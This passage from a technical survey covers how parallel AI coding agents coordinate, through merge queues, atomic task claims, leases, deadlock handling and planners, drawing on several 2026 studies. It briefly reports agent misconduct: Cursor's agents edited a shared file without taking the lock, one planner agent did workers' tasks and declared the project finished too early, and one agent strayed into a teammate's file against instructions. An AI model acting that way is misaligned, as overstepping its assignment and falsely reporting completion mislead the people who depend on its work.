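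Schesch and Ernst suggest giving a wrong resolution twice the weight of a correct one. Gemini then scores 62.5 − 2 × 34.1 = −5.7, while Grok 4 scores 39.7 − 2 × 17.9 = +3.9. They conclude that every model they tested would do more harm than good under this rule, but their own figures give Grok 4 a slightly positive score on Java. These models date from 2025, and some of the "different" code was probably acceptable. Still, the comparison is a good argument for letting an agent say that it doesn't know which side is right.

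Some merge conflicts may not need a language model. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that most conflicts don't require new code, and compares language models with a search for the best combination of existing lines. The models did better when one side of the conflict was much longer, and the search did better when the two sides were similar in length.

In all these experiments, the resolver works mainly from the text of the conflict. An agent in a real repository can also read both task descriptions, look at the commits behind each side and run both sets of tests. For the timeout, it might learn that A raised the value to 60 because one server is slow, and that B chose 45 for no special reason. None of these experiments measures how much that information helps. Teams also differ on who should do the merging. The section on dividing the work discusses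 this, including Cursor's removal of its integrator agent and the merge rates in Anthropic's game-building swarms.

### When the main agent breaks a subagent's work

Merging can also go wrong after the changes are in one place. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild whole programs from scratch, either alone or with subagents writing to the same directory. They saved the code every five or ten minutes and ran hidden tests on each version to find when a working feature broke.

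On randomly chosen tasks, Codex's subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks.

Subagents wrote code in 70 of the runs. In 7 of those, the main agent made a total of 12 edits to subagents' modules where at least five tests failed after each one. These edits broke 197 tests, 108 of which never passed again. The study doesn't report how many similar edits did no harm, so these figures don't show how risky a single edit is.

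The main agents did check their work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang examined 12 runs more closely and found 30 intervals in which at least five tests broke and stayed broken. In 29 of these intervals, an agent afterwards compared the program with a working reference version. In 11 of the 30, the agent reran a broad set of saved inputs and found no difference. Those 11 intervals contained 54% of the lost tests.

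One of these programs was a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. The main agent added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in Solidity ends that way, so the compiler refused many valid programs. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on single-line programs, and they passed.

When the researchers gave the broken code to new sessions, each session wrote its own multi-line programs and ran into the fault within 4 to 38 minutes. The saved inputs had helped confirm that old features still worked, but none of them triggered the fault. After a merge, an agent should therefore write new tests for the code that changed, especially tests that use both branches' features together.

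Parallel work causes only some of this damage. In the long runs with subagents, only 6 of 15 breaks in shared code came from editing or calling a subagent's code, and those 6 accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that these runs lost for good. Single agents broke shared code in the same way, though less often.

Other failures in the study do come directly from combining separate work. In one run, a subagent called another subagent's module with an argument that the module didn't accept, much like the call to `total` in the invoice. The mismatch caused 34 tests to fail, and a third subagent fixed it 80 minutes later. In another run, the main agent merged a commit from a subagent's worktree and left conflict markers in a 7,455-line source file. The program had been passing 747 tests, but it no longer built, so its final score was zero. `git diff --check` finds leftover markers, and a coordinating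 program can refuse any merge that contains them.

### How a merge queue tests changes together

Most teams run automated tests on a pull request before merging it. But if `main` changes after the tests finish, nobody has tested the combined code. A team can require every branch to include the latest `main`, but then each merge makes all the other branches out of date, and their developers have to update and test again. GitHub described this problem when it introduced its merge queue.

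A merge queue automates this work. According to GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*, it tests each change on top of the latest target branch and the pull requests already in the queue. Suppose A's new version of `total` is first in the queue, B's invoice is second, and C's unrelated fix is third.

| Pull request | Code the queue tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `main` + A | Passes and merges |
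| B | `main` + A + B | Doesn't compile, so B leaves the queue |
| C | `main` + A + B + C | Fails because of B |
| C again | `main` + A + C | Passes and merges |

The build conflict never reaches `main`, and B's agent gets an error message that names the faulty call. If B had been ahead of A, A would have been rejected instead, so the agent that has to fix the problem isn't necessarily the one that caused it.

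The queue can test all these combinations at the same time, but each needs its own machine, and one failure can waste the test runs for changes behind it. If ten changes are waiting and each has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the first nine fails and the queue has to repeat some tests. Testing one change at a time avoids this waste, but with a 20-minute test suite it allows at most 72 merges a day, which a large group of agents could easily exceed.

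*Worse Together* (2026) includes a simulation of this shortage. Four agents each have a pull request for the Python library Jinja, and they share one test machine for the 105 minutes before a release. Testing all four would take 130 minutes. The best plan merges three and drops the fourth, so one agent has to give up its place for the others.

GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains that a team has to configure its test system to run the required checks on the queue's combined versions. Otherwise, the queue waits for results that never arrive.

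Even a well-configured queue catches only the problems its tests check for. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) warns that a queue can pass all of a project's visible tests and still merge a combination that fails hidden safety checks. The price cache could easily get through, because the agent that wrote the bulk update had no reason to test it with a cache that didn't exist on its branch. A queue can also reject good changes that work only together. If one pull request changes a function and another updates the calls to it, neither passes alone, so they should be a single pull request.

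Merge queues can also have bugs. On April 23, 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue silently undid changes that teams had already merged. GitHub's *An update on GitHub availability* (2026) explains that this happened when the queue processed several pull requests as a group and squashed each one into a single commit. The resulting commits removed earlier work from the branch. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) reports that it lasted about four and a half hours. The earlier commits were still in each repository's history, so teams could restore the lost changes once they noticed them missing.

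## Claiming tasks and locking files

A claim is a public record that a writer has taken a task or a file, so that others can choose something else before they start. A merge queue can keep changes that break when combined out of `main`, but it acts after both agents have finished, and if they did the same job, half of the work was wasted.

### Advisory claims, enforced locks and leases

An advisory claim works only if other writers look for it and respect it. If agent A puts its name next to `config.yml` in a shared list, agent B can still open the file and change it. A lock is an enforced claim, so the software blocks B's write until A releases the file. A lease is a claim that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it.

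Google decided against enforcing locks in Chubby, the service its programs use to coordinate with each other. Burrows (2006) explains in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that enforcing them would have meant modifying every service whose data they protect. It would also have kept administrators out of files they needed for debugging. Google's developers already wrote checks such as "lock X is held" into their programs, so they expected little benefit from enforcement.

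That last reason is weaker for agents. A check in a program runs every time, but a language model told to check the list may skip it.

### Why a claim must be atomic

Suppose A and B both want work from a shared task list.

| Time | What happens | Owner in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A reads that the invoice bug is free | Nobody |
| 10:00:02 | B reads that the invoice bug is free | Nobody |
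| 10:00:05 | A writes its name | A |
| 10:00:06 | B writes its name | B |

Both agents now start on the same bug. B's claim overwrote A's, which is a lost update in the list itself, and A won't find out unless it reads the list again. Claims have to be atomic, meaning that the check and the write happen as a single operation, as with a version check on a file.

ccheney, in *bd-claim*, describes this race among agents using Beads, a task tracker for coding agents. The `bd-claim` tool finds a free task and assigns it in a single database transaction. When 30 agents competed for one task, one got it and the other 29 learned that they hadn't. A claim takes about 10 milliseconds. Beads' *Agent Coordination* documents a similar `--claim` option in the tracker itself.

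Agents can also claim tasks with the `mkdir` command. If several agents on one machine run `mkdir claims/invoice-bug`, the operating system creates the directory for one of them and returns an error to the rest. Announcements in a chat have no such check, so two agents in the AgentRoom experiments claimed overlapping work at the same moment.

An atomic claim prevents conflicts only between claims made in the same place. `bd-claim` guarantees atomic claims within one workspace on one machine, so agents on two machines with separate copies of the task list could each claim the same bug. To prevent this, they need a shared system that accepts one claim and rejects the other, such as a git repository.

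### Anthropic's C-compiler project

Anthropic used git this way in February 2026, when 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux kernel.

Each agent had its own container and its own clone of the repository, and no agent directed the others. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version of the git commands. The cycle works roughly like this:

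1. An agent picks a task, such as parsing `if` statements.
2. It creates the file `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, commits it and pushes the commit to the shared repository.
3. If another agent has pushed in the meantime, git rejects the push, and the agent has to pull the new commits first. If they concern other tasks, it pushes again. If one of them claims the same task, the two versions of the file conflict and the agent picks something else.
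4. The agent does the work in its own clone.
5. It pulls and merges the other agents' changes, then pushes the result.
6. It deletes the claim file and pushes the deletion. A new session then starts in a fresh container.

The push makes the claim atomic because git accepts a push only if it builds on the latest commit in the shared branch. This is the version check from optimistic concurrency control, applied to the whole repository.

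Git merges two new files without a conflict if they have the same name and contents, so two agents that both wrote "taken" would each proceed as if they had claimed the task. The version in the slides avoids this by putting the agent's name in the file. Agents also have to choose the same filename for the same task, since `parse_if_statement.txt` and `if_parsing.txt` would both be valid claims.

Claiming tasks worked well while the compiler was failing many unrelated tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

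Work on the Linux kernel did not divide up like this. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Better claims would not have helped much, because a single claim on "make the kernel work" would have left 15 agents idle, and the agents couldn't claim different bugs while they were all stuck on the same one.

Carlini solved this with a new test harness that used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selection. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. If one of 64 files was compiled incorrectly, halving the group each time would find it in six builds.

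Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files, so finding them also required searching through pairs of files. The method depends on having a trusted program that does the same job, which most software projects lack.

### Cursor's trials with a shared file

Cursor had much less success when it let agents manage locks themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a group of agents with equal status that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent was supposed to check what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status, using a lock to prevent two agents from taking the same task.

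Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's fuller account of the same work, adds that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also provided a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but the agents rarely used it.

Even when the lock worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, or one to three in the fuller account. These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the agents held the lock.

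Let T be the time that one agent working alone needs for a task, and let s be the fraction of that time during which it must hold the lock. Each task then occupies the lock for sT. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the group can finish at most 1/(sT) tasks per unit of time. One agent alone finishes 1/T. Dividing the two gives the most that the group can achieve, measured in agents working at full speed:

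1/(sT) ÷ 1/T = 1/s.

| Share of each task that needs the lock | Maximum output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 agents |
| 33% | 3 agents |
| 5% | 20 agents |
| 1% | 100 agents |

If waiting was the only loss, an output of two to three agents therefore implies that s was between a third and a half. In a half-hour task, each agent would hold the lock for 10 to 15 minutes, although updating the file takes only a moment.

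There were losses besides waiting. A forgotten lock blocks everyone while nobody is using it, so the agents may have needed the lock for much less time than this.

If an agent takes a lock with one tool call and releases it with another, it holds the lock while the model reasons between the calls, which can take minutes. A harness can avoid this by performing the whole claim in one call. In `bd-claim` and the compiler project, an agent needs exclusive access only while it records the claim, and many agents can then work on different tasks at once.

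Some locks have to last longer. Beads offers each project one "merge slot", which an agent holds while it resolves merge conflicts. If resolving conflicts took 10% of the time spent on each task, the slot would limit the group to the output of ten agents.

Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control on the shared file. Lin found this simpler and more robust, with less overhead, but the agents were still confused about who was doing what. They also avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

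Lin attributes this caution to the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems. Cursor later separated planners from workers, as the next section discusses. Neither account includes a controlled comparison or a figure for output under optimistic control.

Agents at the database company Chroma behaved similarly. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes agents that jointly write a wiki, at first using git to handle conflicts. Of eight abandoned writes, seven were due to a repeated conflict or an outdated read. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." Rejecting a write protects the other agent's text, but if the rejected agent then gives up, its own contribution is lost, just as if it had been overwritten.

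### Keeping a record of finished work

A list of current claims is not enough to prevent repeated work. If one agent fixes a bug and releases its claim, another can claim the same bug an hour later and fix it again. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) used a tool called grite to test how much it helps to also keep a record of finished tasks. Grite stores a task list inside git, needs no central server, and offers advisory leases on tasks.

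The test involved up to 32 agents choosing from a fixed pool of tasks, some of which overlapped. The agents were scripts and the tasks were abstract units of work, with no language model and no source code. With 32 agents, Sarkar measured the following:

| Arrangement | Finished work that repeated an earlier task | Conflicting edits to the task list | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
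| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone removed only a small part of the repetition. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, agents repeated finished tasks more often with leases (180 times) than without any coordination (36 times).

The drop to 0% is less impressive because the scripts always checked the record and skipped whatever was on it. Cursor's trials suggest that real agents might not do this, and Sarkar warns that the numbers will differ for them. The paper also discloses that Sarkar built grite.

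Sarkar also compared grite with a tracker that saves each task as a complete record in a file. Two agents each changed the same task's title and added a label. The file-based tracker kept one agent's record and dropped the other's without warning, as in the configuration file example. grite kept both labels. A task can have only one title, so grite shows the later one, but the earlier one stays in its log. In hundreds of randomly generated tests, copies of the log always produced the same task list and lost no comments.

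### Abandoned claims

An agent can crash or stop before it releases its claim. Carlini once saw Claude accidentally kill its own session, along with the loop that would have started the next one. If Claude had held a claim at the time, the claim file would have stayed in `current_tasks/` until somebody removed it.

An agent can also finish a task without marking it as completed. Anthropic warns that this sometimes happens in Claude Code's agent teams and blocks every task that depends on the finished one. The user then has to check whether the work is done and correct the task list.

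Leases limit the damage from a crash because the claim eventually expires. But *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows that a program can pause while holding a lease, and if the lease expires before it resumes, it may write as if it still held the lease. For a coding agent, the pause could come from a long model call or from waiting for a user to approve an edit.

The usual solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time someone obtains the lease. The writer sends its number with every write, and the storage system rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

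| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A gets a 30-minute lease with number 33 | |
| 10:05 | A asks its user to approve an edit | A waits |
| 10:30 | A's lease expires | |
| 10:31 | B gets the lease with number 34 and writes | Accepted |
| 10:50 | A's user approves, and A writes with number 33 | Rejected, because 33 is lower than 34 |

Without the token, A would overwrite B's work. A version check on the file would also prevent this, but if the lease covered a group of files and A wrote to one that B hadn't changed yet, only the token would stop the write.

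Ordinary file systems don't check such numbers, so every write has to go through software that does. *Claim Plane* describes a program that performs all file operations for the agents and checks each agent's lease and token first. An outside program can bypass these checks by writing to a file directly, but the system detects the unexpected change at the next operation and refuses to continue.

The harness should renew leases, since a model can fail to do it. If the harness renews a three-minute lease every minute while the session is running, a crashed agent blocks others for at most three minutes, and an agent waiting for approval keeps its claim. A session stuck in a loop would also keep its claim, so the harness needs an overall time limit. Expiry doesn't clean up half-finished changes, so the next holder should check for them before it starts.

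### Deadlock

Suppose A has locked `Prices.java` and needs `Invoice.java`, while B has locked `Invoice.java` and needs `Prices.java`. Each waits for the other and neither can continue, which is called a deadlock.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic version of the problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. When all five acted at the same time without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents choosing actions at random deadlocked in 13%.

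Gemini, the worst model, had no deadlocks in 20 runs when the prompt told even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. Three rounds of messages before each action worked equally well, but a single round hardly helped, with 87% of runs still counted as deadlocks. The benchmark also counts a run as a deadlock if the agents run out of time, and the models often kept waiting, so not all of these are deadlocks in the strict sense.

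For files, the corresponding rule is to take locks in a fixed order, such as alphabetically. If everyone has to lock `Invoice.java` before `Prices.java`, nobody can hold `Prices.java` while waiting for `Invoice.java`. This rule is hard for agents to follow because they often discover which files they need in the middle of a task.

Chroma's wiki system prevents deadlock by giving priority to older jobs. If an older job needs a page that a younger one has locked, the younger job has to release its locks and try again later. If a younger job needs a page that an older one has locked, it waits. Jobs therefore wait only for older ones, so they can never end up waiting for each other in a circle.

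Chroma keeps the interrupted job's changes, which a database would normally undo, because repeating an agent's reasoning takes minutes and costs money, and the agent can usually see on its second attempt what it has already done. A half-finished wiki update is still useful, but an agent writing code would need to keep its partial work in a separate copy until it could finish, because something like a half-finished rename can stop a program from compiling.

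### Claims that are too broad or too narrow

Claiming the whole repository prevents every conflict, but it also prevents all parallel work. *Claim Plane* measured this trade-off on 30 feature pairs from CooperBench, half of which were known to conflict. A planning model listed the files and lines that each feature would or might change, and another model wrote the code. The paper tested each policy in 90 runs.

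| Policy | Both features worked | Runs in which one agent had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No claims | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claim everything on the list at the start | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Claim the uncertain parts only when needed | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always one agent at a time | 50.0% | 100% |

Claiming everything at the start more than doubled the success rate, but did so by making almost every agent wait, including in 93.3% of the runs where the features didn't conflict. It was as reliable as running one agent at a time and, by the study's estimate, slightly slower (188 seconds compared with 181).

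Claiming the uncertain parts later allowed much more parallel work, but 46 of the 90 runs ended because an agent tried to change lines that weren't on its list. In 45 of those runs, the list included the right file but the wrong lines. Agents had no way to ask for more lines, so a version that let them extend their claims would probably do much better. The sample is also small, with 30 pairs from only seven programming tasks. The 26.7-point gain from broad claims has a 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 60.0.

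Claiming only the files a task will write can also miss a conflict. Under the stricter test in the UT Austin slides, two tasks conflict if either writes something the other reads or writes. If task A changes `src/api.py` while task B reads it to write tests, they conflict even though they edit different files.

Shared read locks let many agents read a page at once while keeping writers out. Chroma tried them and found that more jobs had to give up their locks. One likely reason is that agents often read a page before editing it. If two agents hold read locks on the same page and both want to write, each has to wait for the other to release its lock.

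Some files need edits from so many agents that no type of claim works well. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that in one of Cursor's later experiments, 1,173 agents changed the same file and caused 7,771 merge conflicts. A lock would have prevented the conflicts but made most of those agents wait. Cursor's newer system uses a short lock to remove the cause. When an agent reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits while another agent splits it up. The file with the most conflicts in the newer run had 47, though Cursor had also changed many other things.

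### People who never see the claims

People often don't see which tasks agents have claimed in a shared project. A Claude Code agent team keeps its task list on the user's machine, so a colleague elsewhere can't see that an agent has taken a bug. grite stores its records outside the project's visible files. Anyone who pulled the compiler project's repository could read `current_tasks/`, but a person fixing a typo would be unlikely to check it.

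Agents may also fail to claim things outside the repository, such as the temporary directory that two sub-agents kept deleting in the study by Li and colleagues. (Infrastructure tools lock the files in which they record the state of servers, as the section on databases and machines describes.)

A check at commit time can apply to both people and agents. *mcp-agent-mail*, a messaging tool for coding agents, records advisory leases on file paths. Its optional git hook, a script that runs before each commit, blocks commits that conflict with another agent's active lease. By then the person has already done the work, so an earlier warning in the editor would be better. Git also skips the hook if the person commits with `--no-verify`.

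Letting people override a claim is sensible, for the same reason that Google's administrators needed access to locked files. If the website is down and an agent has claimed the faulty file, an engineer shouldn't have to wait for the lease to expire. The harness can enforce claims on agents but only warn people. It can also notify an agent immediately when a person changes a file the agent has claimed.

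## Dividing the work before it starts

Claims can't fix a badly divided list of tasks. If two tasks both need `Prices.java`, one agent will have to wait or the agents will have to merge their changes. To find such overlaps before any agent starts, a planner predicts which files and interfaces each task will touch. It then runs independent tasks in parallel and puts dependent ones in order. According to the UT Austin slides, a task is ready to hand out when the planner can name its output and the point where that output will merge with the rest of the work.

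### How a planner builds a schedule

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, describes a small planner of this kind. Each task w has a scope σ(w), which is the set of files it will write, and a set c(w) of contracts it relies on. A contract is anything that one part of a program promises to another, such as the parameters of a function. Two tasks conflict if they write at least one file in common:

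σ(w₁) ∩ σ(w₂) ≠ ∅.

Task w₂ depends on task w₁ if w₁ changes something that w₂ relies on:

σ(w₁) ∩ c(w₂) ≠ ∅.

The planner sorts the tasks so that each one comes after those it depends on. It then takes them in that order and puts each into the earliest batch where no other task writes the same files. This doesn't always produce the fewest possible batches, because there is no known fast way to find the minimum. With four tasks from the earlier examples, the result is:

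| Task | Writes | Relies on | Batch | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: add a tax rate to `total` | `Prices.java` | | 1 | First |
| B: write the invoice | `Invoice.java` | `total` | 1 | After A |
| C: raise the timeout | `config.yml` | | 1 | After B |
| D: raise the attempts | `config.yml` | | 2 | After C |

A and B can run at the same time because they write different files. B's agent learns the new form of `total` before it starts, so it can include the tax rate even though its working copy still has the old function. The build conflict from the section on merging would not occur.

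If the lists are accurate and no tasks depend on each other in a circle, agents running at the same time never write the same file, and nothing merges before the change it relies on. But the program can still break, because running C and D in sequence produces the combination of settings that exceeds the 200-second limit. The planner would detect this only if somebody had listed that limit as a contract.

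### What NP-Bench's scripted scenarios test

Muku tested the planner on NP-Bench, which compares it with two alternatives. In one, agents work without coordination. In the other, software watches their worktrees and warns an agent when a teammate changes a file that matters to it. Scripts make the edits in nine scenarios, and git merges the branches. A scenario succeeds if the merge has no conflicts and the merged code passes a check.

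| Arrangement | Successful scenarios | Merge conflicts | Lines needing rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1 of 9 | 13 | 54 |
| Warnings | 4 of 9 | 12 | 49 |
| Planning | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Without coordination, the agents succeeded in only one scenario, a control with unrelated tasks. Warnings worked as well as planning when one task followed another, because the second agent learned of the change before it wrote anything. When the agents edited simultaneously, the warning arrived after the edit and made no difference.

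Muku also had between 2 and 32 scripted agents rewrite the same file at once. With n agents there were n − 1 conflicts, with or without warnings, and about 4(n − 1) lines to rework. With planning, there were no conflicts at any number of agents tested.

The perfect score for planning is unsurprising. Muku wrote the list of files for each task by hand, and a scripted agent always follows the planner's assignment, so a plan that keeps agents out of each other's files will prevent conflicts in those files as long as the lists are accurate. A real model might ignore its assignment or discover halfway through that it needs a file nobody listed.

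The scripts may also understate how useful warnings are, because a real agent often reads and reasons for several minutes before its first edit, and a warning that arrives during that time could still help.

### Real models and wrong predictions

Muku also includes tests with real models. In the main test, one agent replaces an invoice field called `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, in its own worktree, writes code that adds up invoices. The branches merge cleanly, but the total is wrong unless the second agent uses the new field.

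| Model | No coordination | Warnings | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

This is a large effect, but the planner told the second agent in advance exactly how the field would change, while the warning came later and indicated only that a teammate might be editing something. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of early information from that of precise information, and nobody has tested a warning that is late but detailed. Precision probably matters a lot, since a short description of the other agent's change fixed most of the failures that Xia and colleagues had built into their Django tasks.

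In a separate test, five out of five agents running on a frontier model obeyed an instruction to stay out of a teammate's file. With so few agents, the true rate of disobedience could still be as high as 43% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A stray edit was one cause of Haiku's failures in the invoice test.

The experiments did not test how well a planner can predict which files a task will change, because a person supplied them. The planning model in *Claim Plane* often listed the right file but the wrong lines, so predicting whole files seems much easier, though it makes more tasks wait for each other. Before merging a branch, a harness can catch a wrong prediction by comparing the files the branch changed with the planner's list.

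### How developers divide work among agents

Developers who run several agents already do much of this planning in their heads. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organization who regularly work this way. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. They often started a second session because they were waiting for the first to finish.

Eleven of the 14 people divided tasks so that agents would not touch each other's outputs. One of them had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. Two others were more cautious and gave each agent a separate project, and one accepted overlapping work and resolved the merge conflicts later. All 14 came from the same organization and half were research interns, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

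Long and colleagues then built a planning tool. A developer pastes in a list of tickets (requests for fixes or features) and attaches the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a schedule that the developer can change. In the paper's example, one ticket divides a long list of support requests into pages and another lets users export that list. Both change `tickets.py`, so the tool recommends doing one after the other. A third ticket adds automatic retries to a different program, and the tests for them have to wait until that ticket is done.

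The developer in the example asks whether more agents would finish the work sooner. The tool answers that a fourth agent would not shorten the schedule, because some tasks must wait for others to finish. A project takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks. For example, three half-hour tasks that must be done in order take 90 minutes, however many agents are available.

Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with the tool and similar tasks without it. With the tool, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, and 14 of them preferred it to their usual setup, but they didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents. The tool also logged each session and had a dashboard showing which agents needed attention, so the trial doesn't show how much the planning contributed.

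### Cursor's planners and workers

A plan made at the start can be wrong or become outdated, which was a recurring problem in Cursor's attempts to build a web browser with agents. In one early attempt, an agent drew a graph of the main tasks and their dependencies, and people started other agents on the tasks. This increased output but barely improved the results. According to Lin, the agents could not communicate with each other or give feedback on the project as a whole.

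After its trials with a shared lock file, Cursor tried a planner that set out the whole approach and an executor that handed tasks to workers. The system had to wait for its slowest worker and could not easily change the plan when new problems appeared. Cursor then merged the planner and executor into one agent, which had too many jobs and began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early.

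The final design separates planning from coding but lets the plan change continuously:

1. A root planner takes responsibility for the user's whole request. It studies the current state of the project and creates specific tasks, but writes no code.
2. If part of the project is big enough, the planner starts a subplanner to take charge of that part. Subplanners can start subplanners of their own.
3. A worker picks up one task and completes it in its own copy of the repository. It doesn't communicate with other workers or with any other planner.
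4. When the worker finishes, it writes a handoff, a report on what it did, what it found, what worries it and where it departed from the task.
5. The system sends the handoff to the planner that requested the task. The planner gets the latest code and decides what to do next.

The agents in CooperBench sent each other vague messages and broke promises. Workers that never communicate avoid these problems, but the planner must then tell each worker everything it needs to know about the others' tasks. For example, if the planner doesn't tell the agent writing the invoice about the new tax rate, that agent can't learn it from another worker.

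The wording of the instructions affected how finely the planners divided the work. When Cursor told them to generate "many tasks", they produced only a few. When it asked for 20 to 100 tasks, their plans became much more ambitious.

### Why Cursor accepts some collisions

Cursor at first had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all finished work and merged it. This was meant to prevent hundreds of workers from pushing and resolving conflicts at the same time, but the workers ended up waiting for it. Lin reports that the whole system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. An integrator that spent a minute on each commit could handle only 60. Cursor tried different prompts and then removed the integrator.

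Without an agent in the middle, the repository can still be a bottleneck because all the changes go into it. Anthropic reports that source control became its biggest development bottleneck as daily merges grew more than tenfold, and that it moved to an in-house version control system in five months.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct. Under that rule, a single typo or changed interface could halt the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix the error, and many tried at once and interfered with each other. The agents in the C-compiler project had the same trouble with their kernel bug.

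Without the rule, a worker can leave an unrelated error for someone else and continue with its own task. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but doesn't give a figure. The project was rarely free of errors, so Lin suggests a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

Cursor's agents sometimes change the same file or reorganize the same code, and the system lets them resolve the overlap over a short period. In NP-Bench, by contrast, a single merge conflict counts as a failure.

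Which approach is better depends on what a collision costs. Suppose a task collides with another with probability p, repairing the collision takes r minutes, and avoiding it would delay each task by d minutes on average. Prevention saves time only if

p × r > d.

If one task in five collides and a repair takes ten minutes, collisions add an average of two minutes per task. A planner that makes each task wait five minutes would then waste more time than it saves. The delays in the simulation by Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the wait can be long.

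This calculation assumes that somebody notices the collision. If invoice code calls `total` without a tax rate, the program won't compile, and the next agent that builds it will find the error. The bulk update that left old prices in the cache produced no error message, so that bug could remain for months. Cursor could tolerate many errors because it never intended outsiders to use its browser, but a company's billing system needs more protection.

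A reasonable compromise is to plan the interfaces carefully and let git handle ordinary overlaps between files. When a field changes, telling every affected agent takes a sentence or two, and if nobody does, git won't report the resulting error. Overlapping edits to the same lines are less dangerous because git stops and reports them.

Restructuring the code can also make it easier to divide. In a later run, Cursor's agents split the browser into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but the agents had it working within a few days. They then spent far less time waiting for code to compile, and their output rose to several times its earlier level.

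### Anthropic's game-building swarms

Cursor's planners decide how to divide the project. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when groups of agents mostly had to divide the work themselves. Each group of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum for messages and a repository for code.

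Anthropic tested five models and tracked two measures. The merged fraction is the share of a group's pull requests that had been merged by the end. Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that others also write. If an agent wrote a proportion p of a file, others wrote 1 − p of it. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over its files, with each file weighted by p:

Σ p(1 − p) ÷ Σ p.

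An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores (0 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 1.2, or about 0.13. An agent that wrote 20% of every file it touched scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group.

| Models | Merged fraction | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low, especially in large groups | Agents worked in the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very low |
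| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while also sharing files, and even they shared fairly little code in absolute terms.

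Anthropic regards the low sharing as a failure to work together, but NP-Bench's planner deliberately tries to keep agents in separate files. This is a good way to build parts that have little to do with each other. A game's parts need to fit together, so agents that never touch each other's code might build a worse game. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because every model built bad games that were hard to understand and ran at a speed that didn't suit people.

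Telling the agents how to organize themselves made little difference. One prompt only asked them to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third put one agent in charge as chief executive, but none of them led to a good game.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch called `mvp-game-loop`. Agents in separate clones can all create the branch locally, but once one agent pushes it, git rejects the others' pushes, as it did with competing claims in the C-compiler project.

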